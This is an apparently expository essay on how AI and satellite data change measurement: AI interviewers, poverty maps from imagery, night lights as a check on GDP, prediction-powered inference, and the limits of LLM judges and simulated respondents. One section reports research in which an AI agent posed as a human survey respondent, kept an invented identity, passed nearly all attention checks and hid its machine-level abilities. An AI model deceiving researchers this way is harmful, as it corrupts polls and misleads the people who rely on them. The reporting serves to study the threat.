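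Guven and colleagues describe their comparison of data quality as the first of its kind, but *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) had already described a small trial in a university seminar, where students took part in a human-led and an AI-led interview in random order. According to Rothschild and colleagues, the AI followed the interviewing guidelines about as well as the students did and got answers of similar quality. Neither trial compared AI with experienced professionals, so it is fair to conclude only that AI can match a student assistant in a text chat.

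Speaking produces even more material than typing. *Vocal vs. typed responses in AI-Moderated Interviews* (Valli, 2026) compared 252 AI-run interviews in which people spoke, typed or chose between the two. Spoken answers had 236 percent more words than typed ones, but coders found only 28 percent more themes, or well under half as many per word. The extra themes are worth the added length if a machine reads the answers, but not if a teacher has to.

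None of these experiments checked whether the answers were true. Length, detail and relevance are proxies for a good interview, and they are the easiest things for a company selling interviewing software to improve. They can mislead, because a fluent child can give a long, specific, relevant explanation of a method that doesn't work, while a shy child who understands fractions may type only a few words. To establish validity in the district, researchers would have to show that pupils whose answers suggest they understand fractions also do well when a trusted teacher works through new problems with them.

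### The largest AI-run interview study

Over one week in December 2025, the AI company Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its Claude.ai service to talk with an AI interviewer about their hopes and fears for AI. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. The company believes it is the largest qualitative study ever. At half an hour per conversation, human interviewers would have needed about 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person, not counting translation.

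The study left out everyone without an account, including people who can't afford a device, people who use a rival product, and people who dislike AI enough to avoid it. It also left out account holders who ignored the invitation, and they probably had less to say about AI than those who accepted.

A large sample cannot correct for selection bias. Suppose half of a country's adults use AI, and 80 percent of users and 20 percent of non-users think it has helped them. The true figure for all adults is 50 percent, but a survey of 80,000 randomly chosen users would give about 80 percent, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points. In Anthropic's study, 81 percent of participants said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. That may fairly describe people who use Claude and were willing to discuss it, but it can't be generalized to the public.

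Claude was also involved in most stages: it conducted the interviews, sorted the answers into categories and picked out representative quotes, which people then reviewed. Its follow-up questions clearly affected the answers. Many participants began by talking about productivity, then spoke of spending more time with their families when asked why they wanted it. The follow-up may have uncovered what they really cared about, as a good human interviewer might, or almost anyone asked for a deeper hope behind productivity may come up with something like family. Researchers could find out by randomly varying the follow-up question and measuring how much the ranking of hopes changes.

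### What people tell a machine

People answer differently depending on who is asking, and did so long before AI. The UK's Skills and Employment Survey has asked workers about their jobs since 1986. For the 2024 round, researchers gave the same questionnaire to one group of workers face to face, as usual, and to another through an online panel.

*Skills and Employment Survey 2024* (Butt, Jessop and colleagues, 2025) compared 2,824 face-to-face interviews with 1,892 from the online panel. Answers differed by an average of at least 3 percentage points on 161 of 312 items. Adjusting for any differences between the two groups of respondents in age, education, occupation and much else hardly reduced the number of items with a notable difference. The researchers had also predicted which items people might answer more positively or respectably to an interviewer, and the online answers were less positive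 on 81 percent of those items.

The most likely explanation is that people complain more freely to a screen. This is uncertain because respondents were not randomly assigned to the two versions, and panel members may answer differently after taking many surveys. Butt and colleagues do not say which version is more accurate.

Researchers disagree about whether an AI interviewer is more like a person or a form. Rothschild and colleagues cite work by Tirumala and colleagues (2025) suggesting that AI interviewers may suit highly sensitive topics, where people tend to give a human the respectable answer. They also cite Cuevas and colleagues (2025), who interviewed 399 people with AI agents and found that the agents did worse than human interviewers on sensitive questions. Both could be right, since someone may admit to heavy drinking more readily when no person is listening, but need a person's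 tact to talk about a bereavement. In the Guven experiment, only students talking to the AI skipped questions, perhaps because they felt freer to refuse or cared less about being polite.

How candidly people answer also depends on how their answers will be used. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) reports research finding that AI interviewers change how job candidates behave and cannot detect when candidates exaggerate. A pupil who knows that the interview decides which class she joins is closer to a job candidate than to someone answering an anonymous survey.

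An interviewer might also change the opinion it is supposed to record. Rothschild and colleagues warn that an AI interviewer may signal approval or disapproval through its wording or tone without anyone intending it, and that this is harder to control when the AI speaks aloud. A slight slant might affect people's answers, whether or not it changes what they believe. An organization that wanted a particular answer could go further and have its interviewer argue for it before asking the question.

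Comparing results over time may be the biggest practical problem for anyone trying to notice when a measure drifts away from the goal. If the UK survey had simply moved online in 2024, workers might have seemed less positive about their jobs than in the previous round even if nothing at work had changed. The researchers can allow for this only because they ran both versions in the same round. AI interviews will often have this problem because companies update their models without notice. Guven and colleagues warn that one part of a sample can then differ from another because of the update alone. If a district's pupils seemed more confused in March than in February, the district would have to work out whether the tutors had got worse or the interviewer had changed. Keeping a fixed copy of the model, as Guven and colleagues did, avoids the problem but means using an increasingly outdated model.

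### AI agents that answer surveys

Language models also produce long, specific, relevant answers when they fill in surveys. Some researchers openly use them as simulated respondents to test a questionnaire before people see it. The danger is AI agents that pose as people. Online panels pay for completed surveys, so anyone who can run such an agent cheaply has a financial reason to do so. People who want to shift a poll's results also have a reason to use one.

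Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built an AI agent to test whether the usual defenses of online surveys would stop it. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (*PNAS*, November 2025), he reports that it passed 99.8 percent of 6,000 standard attention checks. These are questions that catch careless people and simple bots, for example by telling the reader to pick a particular answer. The agent kept to an invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and matched its writing to that identity's level of education. It also got past questions that are easy for a machine but too hard for most people, where a correct answer would have given it away.

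Adding more checks of this kind won't help much. If each check independently catches the agent 0.2 percent of the time, the agent will pass ten in a row 98 percent of the time. People fail more often because they get distracted. Suppose a survey has 950 human respondents and 50 agents, and 5 percent of the people fail a check. Removing everyone who failed would discard about 47 people and, most likely, no agents, which would slightly raise the agents' share of the data.

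A small share of AI agents can badly distort a poll if they all give the same answer. If real opinion is evenly split, replacing 5 percent of respondents with such agents produces a five-point lead. A sample ten times as large, with the same share of agents, would show the same false lead and make it look more certain.

Since questions cannot reliably separate people from agents, the more promising defenses control who can answer. The online panel in the UK study recruits its members from an earlier survey of randomly chosen addresses, so nobody can join by creating many accounts. That limits large-scale fraud, but a member can still have a chatbot fill in the questionnaire. Guven and colleagues dealt with this by having students come in person and sit in a room next to the interviewers. Rothschild and colleagues want every survey that uses AI to disclose how many of its respondents were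 human, what the AI did and how people checked its work. This rule would address researchers who knowingly use synthetic answers, but it wouldn't help those who don't realize that some of their answers came from AI.

Not everyone accepts that the threat is existential. In *Responsible AI to Advance Survey Design and Data Collection*, a keynote to a conference on US government surveys, Yan (2026) argued that the threat to surveys is irresponsible use of AI, not AI itself. This seems right for AI interviewers and AI coding, where the researcher chooses how to use the tool, but less convincing for AI respondents, where someone else makes that choice.

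The secure methods are also slow and expensive. Interviewers for the UK survey started with 21,475 addresses and took ten months to complete 2,824 interviews, while Anthropic's AI conducted more than 80,000 in a week. AI has therefore expanded measurement most where someone already knows who is answering. A school, for example, can watch its pupils talk to the AI interviewer in a classroom and have a teacher follow up with a few. A pollster who buys answers from strangers online can't be sure who is answering, and those cheap polls were one of the main ways outsiders could check government and company claims about how satisfied people were.

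## Measuring poverty and economic activity from satellite images

A satellite can photograph a village whether or not the villagers own phones or trust interviewers, and an AI agent can't answer for them as it could in a survey. This makes satellite images attractive where surveys are rare. *Poverty Mapping* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of one Demographic and Health Survey, a standard source of household data in poorer countries, at $1.5 million to $2 million. Official poverty figures often come out months or years late.

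To map poverty from satellite images, researchers first have to learn what rich and poor places look like from above. They learn this from places where surveys have already recorded how people live, because the images don't show poverty directly.

### From surveyed villages to a map

Interviewers visit a cluster, which is roughly a village or a city neighborhood, and ask 20 to 30 households what they own and what their homes are made of. Researchers combine each household's answers into an asset index. On the International Wealth Index, for example, a household scores 0 if it has none of the listed assets and 100 if it has all of them, including a car, a television and a flush toilet. Researchers then average the household scores to get the cluster's score. To protect privacy, the survey program shifts the cluster's published location at random by up to 2 kilometers in towns and usually up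 to 5 in the countryside.

The researchers then collect images of the same places, often from Landsat satellites. Each Landsat pixel covers 30 by 30 meters, so a single hut is too small to make out, but roads, fields and built-up areas show clearly. Infrared bands add information about plants and soil moisture. Because the published locations are inexact, each image usually covers a square 6 or 7 kilometers across. The researchers train a neural network to predict the survey scores from the images, test it on clusters they held back from training, and run it on places that no interviewer visited.

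Jean, Burke and colleagues introduced the approach in *Combining Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Predict Poverty*, published in *Science* in 2016. They first trained a neural network to use daytime images to predict night-time brightness, for which data are plentiful. They then used what the network had learned to predict wealth.

### Tempov and the harder test of change

A village looks very different in the dry and rainy seasons, even when its wealth hasn't changed. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues, 2026) presents Tempov, a model designed to handle these seasonal differences. The researchers pretrained it on three million pairs of Landsat images from about 250,000 settlements around the world, each pair showing one place in two seasons of the same year. One copy of the network summarizes the first image as a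 list of numbers, and a second copy is trained to produce a matching summary from the other image. The second copy does better if its summary reflects lasting features, such as roads and buildings, rather than the season. This stage needs no survey data. Afterwards, the researchers adjust a small number of added parameters so that the model predicts survey scores.

They judge the predictions by R², which compares the model's errors with those of a crude rule that gives every place the average score:

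*R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average)*

A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than the crude rule scores 0. Trained on nearly complete census data, Tempov scored 0.87 for Malawi in 2008 and 0.85 in 2018, and 0.74 for Mozambique in 2007 and 0.73 in 2017.

R² can also be negative, if the predictions are less accurate than using the national average for every place. When Zheng and colleagues used each country's earlier census to predict its later one, R² was 0.42 in Malawi and −0.71 in Mozambique. So Mozambique's local figures from 2007 were a less accurate guide to its local figures in 2017 than the new national average alone.

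A map of wealth levels can be accurate mostly because it shows where the cities are. To judge a policy, a government needs to know which places have become richer or poorer since the policy began, and an accurate map of levels may not show this. Suppose villages' wealth scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and a model reaches an R² of 0.85 in each of two years. Its typical error is then about 8 points. If the errors in the two years were unrelated, the typical error in the estimated change would be about 11 points, more than twice the real change if most villages had gained or lost only about 5. In practice the errors partly cancel, because a model that underestimates a fishing village's wealth in one year will probably underestimate it again ten years later.

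Tempov's R² for change over a decade was 0.69 in Malawi and 0.46 in Mozambique, while the older models often did little better than chance. These results are impressive, but they come from training on full censuses at both ends of the decade, and a government with both censuses hardly needs satellite images to find out which villages progressed. In a more realistic test that used the full recent census but only 5 percent of the historical data, R² for change fell to 0.31 in Malawi and 0.29 in Mozambique. A map with that accuracy gives some information about which areas progressed but leaves most of the differences between them unexplained.

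Zheng and colleagues also trained Tempov on surveys from 34 African countries and mapped wealth across the continent for 2015 and 2025. Producing the map took about three hours of computing. R² for wealth levels was 0.63. In countries left out of the training data, the model ranked places by wealth well but estimated their absolute wealth less reliably.

The researchers had no continent-wide survey to check the map of change against. They found that the map broadly agrees with national trends in income per person, and that local temperature trends and nearby conflict predict changes in wealth better than national institutions do. They warn against reading this as cause and effect. Heat also affects vegetation, which the model uses to estimate wealth, so part of the link with temperature could come from changes in vegetation rather than in villagers' wealth.

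### Why estimated effects come out too small

Even a map that correctly shows which places gained will usually understate how much. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, explain this with an image that looks like a place scoring 80. If the model has seen only one such place in training, and thousands that scored about 70, it will keep its average error low by predicting something nearer 70. The same happens at the bottom of the scale, so poor places come out too rich and rich places too poor. This is called shrinkage. In the simplest case, the prediction *Ŷ* follows a straight line,

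*Ŷ = kY + m*

where *Y* is the true score, *k* is a number between 0 and 1, and *m* is a constant. Suppose a government randomly chooses some villages for a program and later compares their predicted scores with those of the other villages. The constant *m* drops out of the comparison:

*(k × Y_program + m) − (k × Y_other + m) = k × (Y_program − Y_other)*

The estimated effect is therefore *k* times the true one. Suppose *k* is 0.6, *m* is 16, and the program raises average scores from 30 to 40. The model will predict an average of 34 for villages without the program and 40 for those with it, so the gain will appear to be 6 points instead of 10. A government that had decided to continue the program only if the gain was at least 8 would wrongly cancel it. Studying more villages would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't correct this error. The model would also understate harm, so a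 policy that made villages 10 points poorer would appear to make them only 6 points poorer.

When a model makes the best possible predictions from its images, *k* equals R². Pettersson and colleagues' models for Africa roughly fit this rule, with an R² of about 0.75 and a *k* of 0.79. By this rule, a model that explained 30 percent of the variation in change would show less than a third of a program's real effect.

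For their first correction, the researchers estimate *k* and *m* by comparing predicted with true scores in surveyed places left out of the model's training data. They then reverse the line by converting every prediction to *(Ŷ − m)/k*. In the example, this turns 34 back into 30 and leaves 40 unchanged, which restores the full 10-point difference.

This works if the relationship is a straight line, if it is the same in the villages under study as in the surveyed ones, and if the remaining errors are unrelated to the program. The last condition can easily fail, and dividing by *k* doesn't correct the errors that result. Suppose the program hands out metal roofs. A model that has learned to associate metal roofs with wealth may predict that the villagers have also acquired refrigerators, and so exaggerate the gain. If the program pays school fees instead, the images may not change at all, and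 the model may miss the gain.

The second method, Tweedie's correction, allows the adjustment to vary along the scale:

*corrected score = (Ŷ + σ² × s) / k*

Here *σ²* is the variance of the model's random errors, and *s* is the slope of the log density of predictions in the same group, evaluated at that prediction. The formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and unrelated to the program, but it does not require the straight-line correction to be right everywhere.

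In simulations with known effects, uncorrected predictions recovered only about 54 percent of the true effect, and both corrections recovered almost exactly all of it. The result for Tweedie's correction is puzzling. Its extra term averages roughly zero within each group, so in theory it changes the scores of individual villages but not the gap between the groups, and only dividing by *k* should correct that gap. Yet Pettersson and colleagues report setting *k* to 1 in these tests. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the linear correction is easier to trust.

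They also compared places that had received World Bank or Chinese aid projects with places that had not, first using survey scores and then using predictions. The uncorrected predictions agreed well with the surveys, scoring 0.958 on a measure where 1 is perfect, and Tweedie's correction raised this to 0.998. Prediction-powered inference, which corrects predictions with fresh survey data from the places under study, scored 0.981 when a tenth of the data was fresh. Shrinkage may therefore matter less in some real comparisons than in the simulations. But the comparison tests only whether predictions can replace a survey. It cannot show what the aid achieved, because the projects were not assigned at random.

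### Choosing which places get aid

Governments also use poverty maps to choose where to send money, so the error for each place matters. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, trained a model on about 70,000 neighborhoods in 38 African countries. Its R² of 0.75 is close to the best in the field. They gave each neighborhood a range that should contain its true score 90 percent of the time. They checked these ranges against surveyed neighborhoods that the model had not seen and widened them as needed.

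The median range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point index. A range that wide around an average neighborhood's score runs from about 18 to 47. Households at the lower end have basic floors and few durable goods, while those at the upper end have televisions and refrigerators.

Suppose a government gives aid to every neighborhood that scores 20 or less. If it relied on the predictions alone, it would wrongly exclude 20 percent of the eligible neighborhoods and wrongly include 13 percent of the ineligible ones. *Beyond Point Predictions* proposes a method that can also return "indeterminate". The method holds both error rates to 5 percent and still classifies 69 percent of neighborhoods. Interviewers could visit the rest. In simulations for 17 countries, combining the predictions with visits delivered more aid per eligible recipient than either surveying every neighborhood or dividing the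 money among all neighborhoods.

The error limits hold only on average, and only if the surveyed neighborhoods used for checking resemble those where the government applies the map. Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, found that performance can vary widely within one small country. They combined satellite data with mobile phone records from 2013 to rank nearly 14,000 local divisions in Sri Lanka. Their best model identified 83 percent of the poorest quarter, as measured by an asset index from the census, compared with 45 percent when they chose the places that were darkest at night and the 25 percent expected from choosing at random.

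The researchers then left out one province at a time and tested the model on it. The model identified 94 percent of the poorest quarter in Western Province, which includes the country's most urbanized areas, but only 46 percent in the conflict-affected Northern Province. It was also somewhat less accurate for places that differed sharply from their neighbors, such as a poor settlement in a wealthy district.

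The asset index itself is an imperfect measure of poverty. Algama and colleagues compared it with official estimates of how many people fall below the consumption poverty line in each of 331 larger divisions. The index identified only 17 of the 25 poorest divisions by consumption, so even a model that reproduced it perfectly would miss nearly a third of them.

### Night lights and official growth figures

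Governments report their own economic growth, and some have reasons to exaggerate it. Satellites provide an outside check because growing economies tend to become brighter at night. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates*, compared night lights in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013 with their reported gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces.

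Martinez estimated the percentage by which reported GDP rises when lights grow by 1 percent, and found that this elasticity was larger in autocracies. For instance, if lights that were 10 percent brighter went with 3 percent growth in democracies and 4 percent in autocracies, the extra point would suggest exaggeration. The main estimate is that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 percent. *How Much Should We Trust the Dictators GDP Growth Estimates*, the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the research, gives the example of a true rate of 2 percent reported as 2.7. At those rates, an economy that had grown by 49 percent over twenty years would appear to have grown by 70. Magee and Doces (2015), in *Reconsidering Regime Type and Growth*, had earlier used lights to estimate that dictatorships overstate growth by 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points a year.

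Satellite measurements of night-time light are a useful check on official figures because their errors have a different source. A statistics office that inflates GDP does not change the amount of light recorded, at least while officials have no reason to add lighting to influence the measurement. A poverty map produced by a model trained on survey scores offers less protection, because the model will reproduce any falsification in those scores.

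Economists dispute how well lights track growth. Gibson, Kim and Li (2024), in *Luminosity and Local Economic Growth*, point out that satellites now record lights at about 1:30 or 3 in the morning, long after most people have finished eating or shopping. In one experiment in a dark wilderness, making a light visible from space took a bank of 1,000-watt lamps, and the satellite detected it on only half the nights. Most of the relationship between lights and GDP comes from newly lit areas, such as a growing suburb with street lights, rather than from brighter lights in places already lit, and farming hardly shows up in the data.

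Like the poverty maps, night lights show levels much better than changes. Across three studies of the US and China that Gibson and colleagues review, lights explained on average 50 times as much of the variation between places as of the variation over time. The researchers also reanalyzed the 2012 study that introduced economists to night lights. When they excluded growth that common yearly trends could explain, the study's R² for change fell from 0.77 to 0.21.

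Noisy data alone would not produce Martinez's result. Without exaggeration, the same economic growth would have to create less measured light in autocracies than in democracies, which could happen if, say, more of the growth in autocracies came from farming. In an early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator’s GDP Estimates* (2017), Martinez reports that differences in economic structure, urbanization and access to electricity do not explain the gap. The gap also widens in years of low growth, before elections, and after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid and so no longer benefits from looking poor. It is hard to see why street lighting would follow that pattern, so exaggeration remains the better explanation.

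The 35 percent figure is less certain than the finding that autocracies exaggerate. It depends on the assumption that democracies report growth honestly, but Chan and coauthors used night lights in a 2019 working paper to argue that democracies overstate growth too, and that support for the government rises afterward. If they are right, 35 percent is how much more autocracies exaggerate than democracies do. It is also an average over many countries and years, so an investor cannot use it to judge whether one country's latest growth figure is false.

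Checks on smaller areas are even less reliable. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) uses lights to check the GDP figures of Chinese prefectures, the administrative level below provinces. It estimates the relationship between lights and GDP for China as a whole, applies it to each prefecture, and finds that local figures were about 2.3 percentage points too high on average from 2011 to 2019. The paper acknowledges that the national relationship may not fit every prefecture. Gibson and colleagues found this problem in China, where the elasticity depends on the size of the area and is higher in cities than elsewhere. The estimate supports other evidence of exaggeration, but it is weak grounds for accusing a particular prefecture of inflating its figures.

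### What leaves no visible trace

Tan and colleagues distinguish four ways of defining poverty, which can identify different people as poor. The monetary approach is based on income or spending. The capability approach is based on whether people can live a life they have reason to value, which includes being healthy and educated. The third approach is based on exclusion, such as discrimination that keeps a group out of jobs or politics. In the fourth, the participatory approach, poor people help define poverty.

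Satellites mostly capture material wealth that has accumulated on the land. They measure current income and spending much less well, and Zheng and colleagues could not test Tempov on either because few public records link income or spending to exact locations. A family that skips meals after a bad harvest may still have the same roof, bicycle and radio. Debt is not visible from above, and a household that borrows to put up a new building may even look richer. A single score for a 6-kilometer square also cannot show which families are poor, or whether a husband eats while his wife and children go hungry.

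Satellite images show even less about health, safety and learning. An image may show a new school building, but it cannot show whether the teacher turns up or the children can read. Nor can it show whether a clinic has medicine, whether women feel safe walking to it, or whether its staff turn away people from a particular ethnic group. A model might still predict some of these things because they tend to correlate with visible wealth. But its predictions would be least reliable for a village with good roads and bad schools, where officials would most need a separate measure of learning.

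## How much ground truth cheap AI measures still need

Cheap AI measures depend on expensive ones. Researchers use household surveys to build satellite maps of poverty, and a school district can't rely on an AI's ratings of its pupils until trusted teachers have assessed some of the same children. AI can make measurement much cheaper overall only if the expensive measurements it still needs are few enough to afford and somebody keeps paying for them.

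### Correcting many predictions with a few labels

Suppose an AI interviewer talks with all 100,000 pupils in the district and rates each child's understanding of fractions from 0 to 100. The average rating is 68. Teachers also spend an hour with each of 100 random pupils, and for those pupils the AI's ratings average 8 points higher than the teachers'. The obvious correction is to subtract 8 points from the district average, which gives 60.

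Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method with valid margins of error. Statisticians call each trusted observation a label. If *f* is the prediction, *Y* the true value, *N* the number of cases without labels and *n* the number with them, then

*estimate = (average of f over the N cases) − (average of f − Y over the n labeled cases)*

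and the variance of the estimate is

*σ²(f) / N + σ²(f − Y) / n*

The first term almost vanishes when *N* is large. The second term depends on how much the AI's errors vary from pupil to pupil, not on their average size. If the AI scored every pupil exactly 8 points too high, one label would be enough to correct it.

Suppose the teachers' scores have a standard deviation of 20 points (a variance of 400), and the AI's ratings explain 75 percent of that variance, leaving an error variance of 100. If the district ignored the AI and had teachers assess 400 pupils, the variance of its estimate would be 400/400, or 1. With the AI's ratings, it gets almost the same variance by having teachers assess only 100 pupils, because 100/100 is also 1 and the ratings add only 0.003. At $60 an hour, the teachers' time costs $6,000 instead of $24,000, though the district must also pay for the AI interviews.

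With plenty of well-scaled predictions, the share of labels still needed is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between predictions and truth. The district would need 40 of its 400 assessments if ρ² were 0.9, and 360 if it were 0.1. By this rule, the best satellite maps of village wealth in Africa could save about three quarters of the survey work. Tempov's estimates of changes in that wealth would save less than a third in a realistic test.

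Bad predictions can make the estimate worse if their errors vary more than the true values do. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) fixes this by multiplying the predictions by a weight chosen from the data. A weight of 0 removes the predictions from the estimate, so the result is essentially never worse than using the labels alone.

Practical savings can be well short of fourfold. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used 30 human labels and 60,000 AI judgments to estimate how many of the top four results of a product search were relevant. Adding the AI judgments reduced the standard error by 21 percent, about as much as increasing the number of human labels from 30 to 48. Using 3,000 AI judgments would have worked nearly as well as using 60,000. With 100 human labels, the same method ranked three versions of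 a live search system, and a later trial with customers confirmed the ranking. As a rule of thumb, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which makes each human label worth about one and a half.

### When an old correction stops working

The method assumes that the labeled pupils are a random sample, from the same period, of the pupils whose average the district wants to know, but optimization can break that assumption.

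Suppose the district measures the 8-point error in September, then spends the winter keeping whichever tutors get the highest AI ratings. By March the average rating has risen to 78. Teachers would still put the true figure at 60, because the tutors have taught children to explain fluently without improving their understanding. If the district subtracts the old 8 points, it will report a score of 70 with a narrow margin of error, and therefore a false gain of 10 points. The district could detect this mistake with 100 new assessments by teachers, but not with another million AI ratings.

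Experiments with AI judges, models that grade other models' answers, have produced the same kind of failure. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fitted a correction to a judge's scores using one chatbot's answers, then applied it to other versions of the chatbot. The correction worked for three similar versions, but the corrected scores were much too high for a deliberately unhelpful one. A small set of new labels revealed the error. The labels came from GPT-5 rather than people, so the experiment shows that corrections can fail to carry over, but not how closely corrected scores match human judgment.

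Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a correction borrowed from one model can mislead when applied to another. Fiedler had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions and measured how well they separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. One judge scored 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models with the same labels could lead to a confident but false conclusion that the better model was worse. The correction magnifies any such mismatch more when the judge is weaker.

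Acting on a measure also carries its errors into later data. If the district misjudges which pupils need help this year, next year's data will come from children affected by that mistake. Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, simulated such feedback loops, including one based on a study of an educational program. The usual margins of error contained the right answer much less often than they should have, even after repeated retraining. The paper's remedy requires new labels in every round and an estimate of how strongly each decision changes the population.

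Teachers therefore have to keep producing new labels for each version of the tutor, as with random checks of transcripts. Labeling a thousand versions at 100 labels each would take teachers 100,000 hours per round. That is a quarter of what they would need without the AI, but still more than any district could spare, so a district would have to run fewer versions or change them less often.

### The factor-of-two limit

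AI developers face a similar problem whenever they release a model. Expert graders are slow and expensive, so developers often have an existing model judge the new one's answers, then use a few human labels to correct its verdicts. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved a limit on how much this method can reduce the need for human labels.

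Their main theorem covers answers that are either right or wrong. Suppose the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the new model's answers are. Then no unbiased correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half, however many verdicts the judge supplies. The proof first shows that no unbiased method can beat a well-tuned version of prediction-powered inference here, so the saving depends only on ρ². It then shows that ρ² is at most 0.5 for such a judge.

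A good model makes few mistakes, so a judge that is no more accurate than the model makes at least as many mistakes as there are to find. Suppose the new model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, and the judge's verdict is wrong on 100 of them. In the best case, the judge flags all 100 wrong answers, along with 100 right ones. That gives a ρ² of 0.44, and 222 labels combined with the judge's verdicts are as informative as 400 labels alone. If the judge's errors were half false alarms and half missed mistakes, ρ² would be only 0.20, and the developer would need about 320 labels. A judge that passed every answer would be correct 90 percent of the time but would not reduce the number of labels needed.

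High agreement with experts is therefore weak evidence that a judge is useful. It doesn't even guarantee that the judge will rank models correctly. Suppose several new models answer a set of yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too. If the developer grades them against the judge's answers, the best model gets the lowest score, because each extra right answer differs from the judge's.

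Dorner and colleagues also measured the possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, where experts choose the better of two chatbot replies. The savings factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged a much weaker one, and on MMLU it was often far below two. Letting the judge express uncertainty raised the factor, but not above two for the strongest models. Those models are now old, but the theorem concerns only how accurate the judge is compared with the model it judges, so better judges will face the same limit when they assess better models.

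The limit loosens when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the possible saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four. The judge may be more accurate where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where someone has trained a specialist checker.

The theorem also assumes that evaluators choose which cases to label at random, but choosing them selectively can work better. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) recommends concentrating human ratings on the kinds of case where AI ratings predict them poorly. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied platforms that use earlier votes to decide which pair of models people should compare next. In simulations, their method cut costs by up to 53 percent without losing precision,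 but they also proved that some comparisons must still be chosen at random unless the AI judge is perfect. Human votes are scarce even for well-known rankings. In October 2026, Arena, a site where people compare AI models, had so few votes on mathematics that the true rank of its top-ranked model could have been anywhere from first to 29th.

The limit barely weakens the optimists' case when only one average is being estimated, because the district can afford 400 labels if 200 are not enough. It matters more when many systems need to be assessed and they keep changing, as AI models do.

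### Whether simulated people can replace real ones

One way around the shortage is to have AI supply the labels too. Researchers describe a person to a language model and ask it to answer a survey as that person would. Early results looked promising. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites work in which models' moral judgments correlated with people's at more than 0.90. But a model can reproduce typical answers well and still provide very little information about any particular person.

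Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested whether four language models could predict people's survey answers better than a simple table of the usual answers from people of the same age, sex, education and similar traits. On a survey of American attitudes, the table correctly predicted 59 percent of individual answers, and the best model only matched it. On a survey of values in 63 countries, the table got 39 percent right and the models got between 17 and 28 percent.

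The models did better at estimating how a whole population's answers were distributed, especially when the researchers asked for the distribution directly. But they greatly exaggerated the differences between groups. Political views explain about 1.5 percent of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67 percent among simulated ones. Someone using the simulated answers to find the group with the strongest views would have picked the wrong group in about half of the US cases.

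"Digital twins" give the model far more information by supplying a long record of one real person's earlier answers. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) tested whether twins could make up for missing respondents. They took existing twins of 2,058 Americans, each of whom had answered more than 500 questions, and compared them with the real people on 12 behavioral experiments.

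One experiment tested how the framing of a choice affects what people choose. The effect was 0.76 standard deviations among people and 0.94 among their AI twins, which is fairly close. But among people who saw the same version, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003, so the twins' answers gave almost no information about how those people differed from one another. Prediction-powered inference gains nothing from such twins, because it needs predictions of who will differ from the average.

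The highest correlation in any of the 12 experiments was 0.26, enough to reduce the variance by at most 6.7 percent. Wang and colleagues then considered a case in which each study had recruited only 90 percent of its planned respondents. At the studies' actual sizes, the twins could not make up for the missing 10 percent in any of them.

Those twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, an old model, so Wang and colleagues also tried newer ones on questions about how Democrats and Republicans see each other, where knowing someone's party should help a lot. The average correlation was 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.22 for GPT-5.4, and no model reduced the variance by more than 6.9 percent. More recent models may do better, but capability is probably not the only problem. People with similar records often answer a new question differently, and the records may not contain the reason.

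Researchers also can't safely use twins for averages alone. In four of the 12 experiments, the twins' average effect was in the opposite direction from the real one, and researchers needed human data to find out which four. In *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins* (2025), twins gave answers close to the middle of the scale and expressed much less distrust of the health care system than real people did on some questions. A ministry that relied on them could miss discontent it needed to know about.

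Simulated people may still be useful for testing a questionnaire, but they are least useful for detecting something new. For example, if this year's tutors have made children dislike mathematics, simulated pupils based only on last year's answers cannot show it.

### Whether anyone is still collecting ground truth

Many satellite models of poverty learn from the Demographic and Health Surveys, a program that has run more than 400 national surveys in over 90 countries since 1984. According to Our World in Data's *The Demographic and Health Surveys brought crucial data*, the program cost about $47 million a year and was the only source for the United Nations' estimates of maternal deaths in 24 countries. In early 2025 the US government, the program's main funder, ended its support while surveys were under way in 23 countries. In ten of those countries, interviewers had collected the data but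 the analysis and reports were unfinished.

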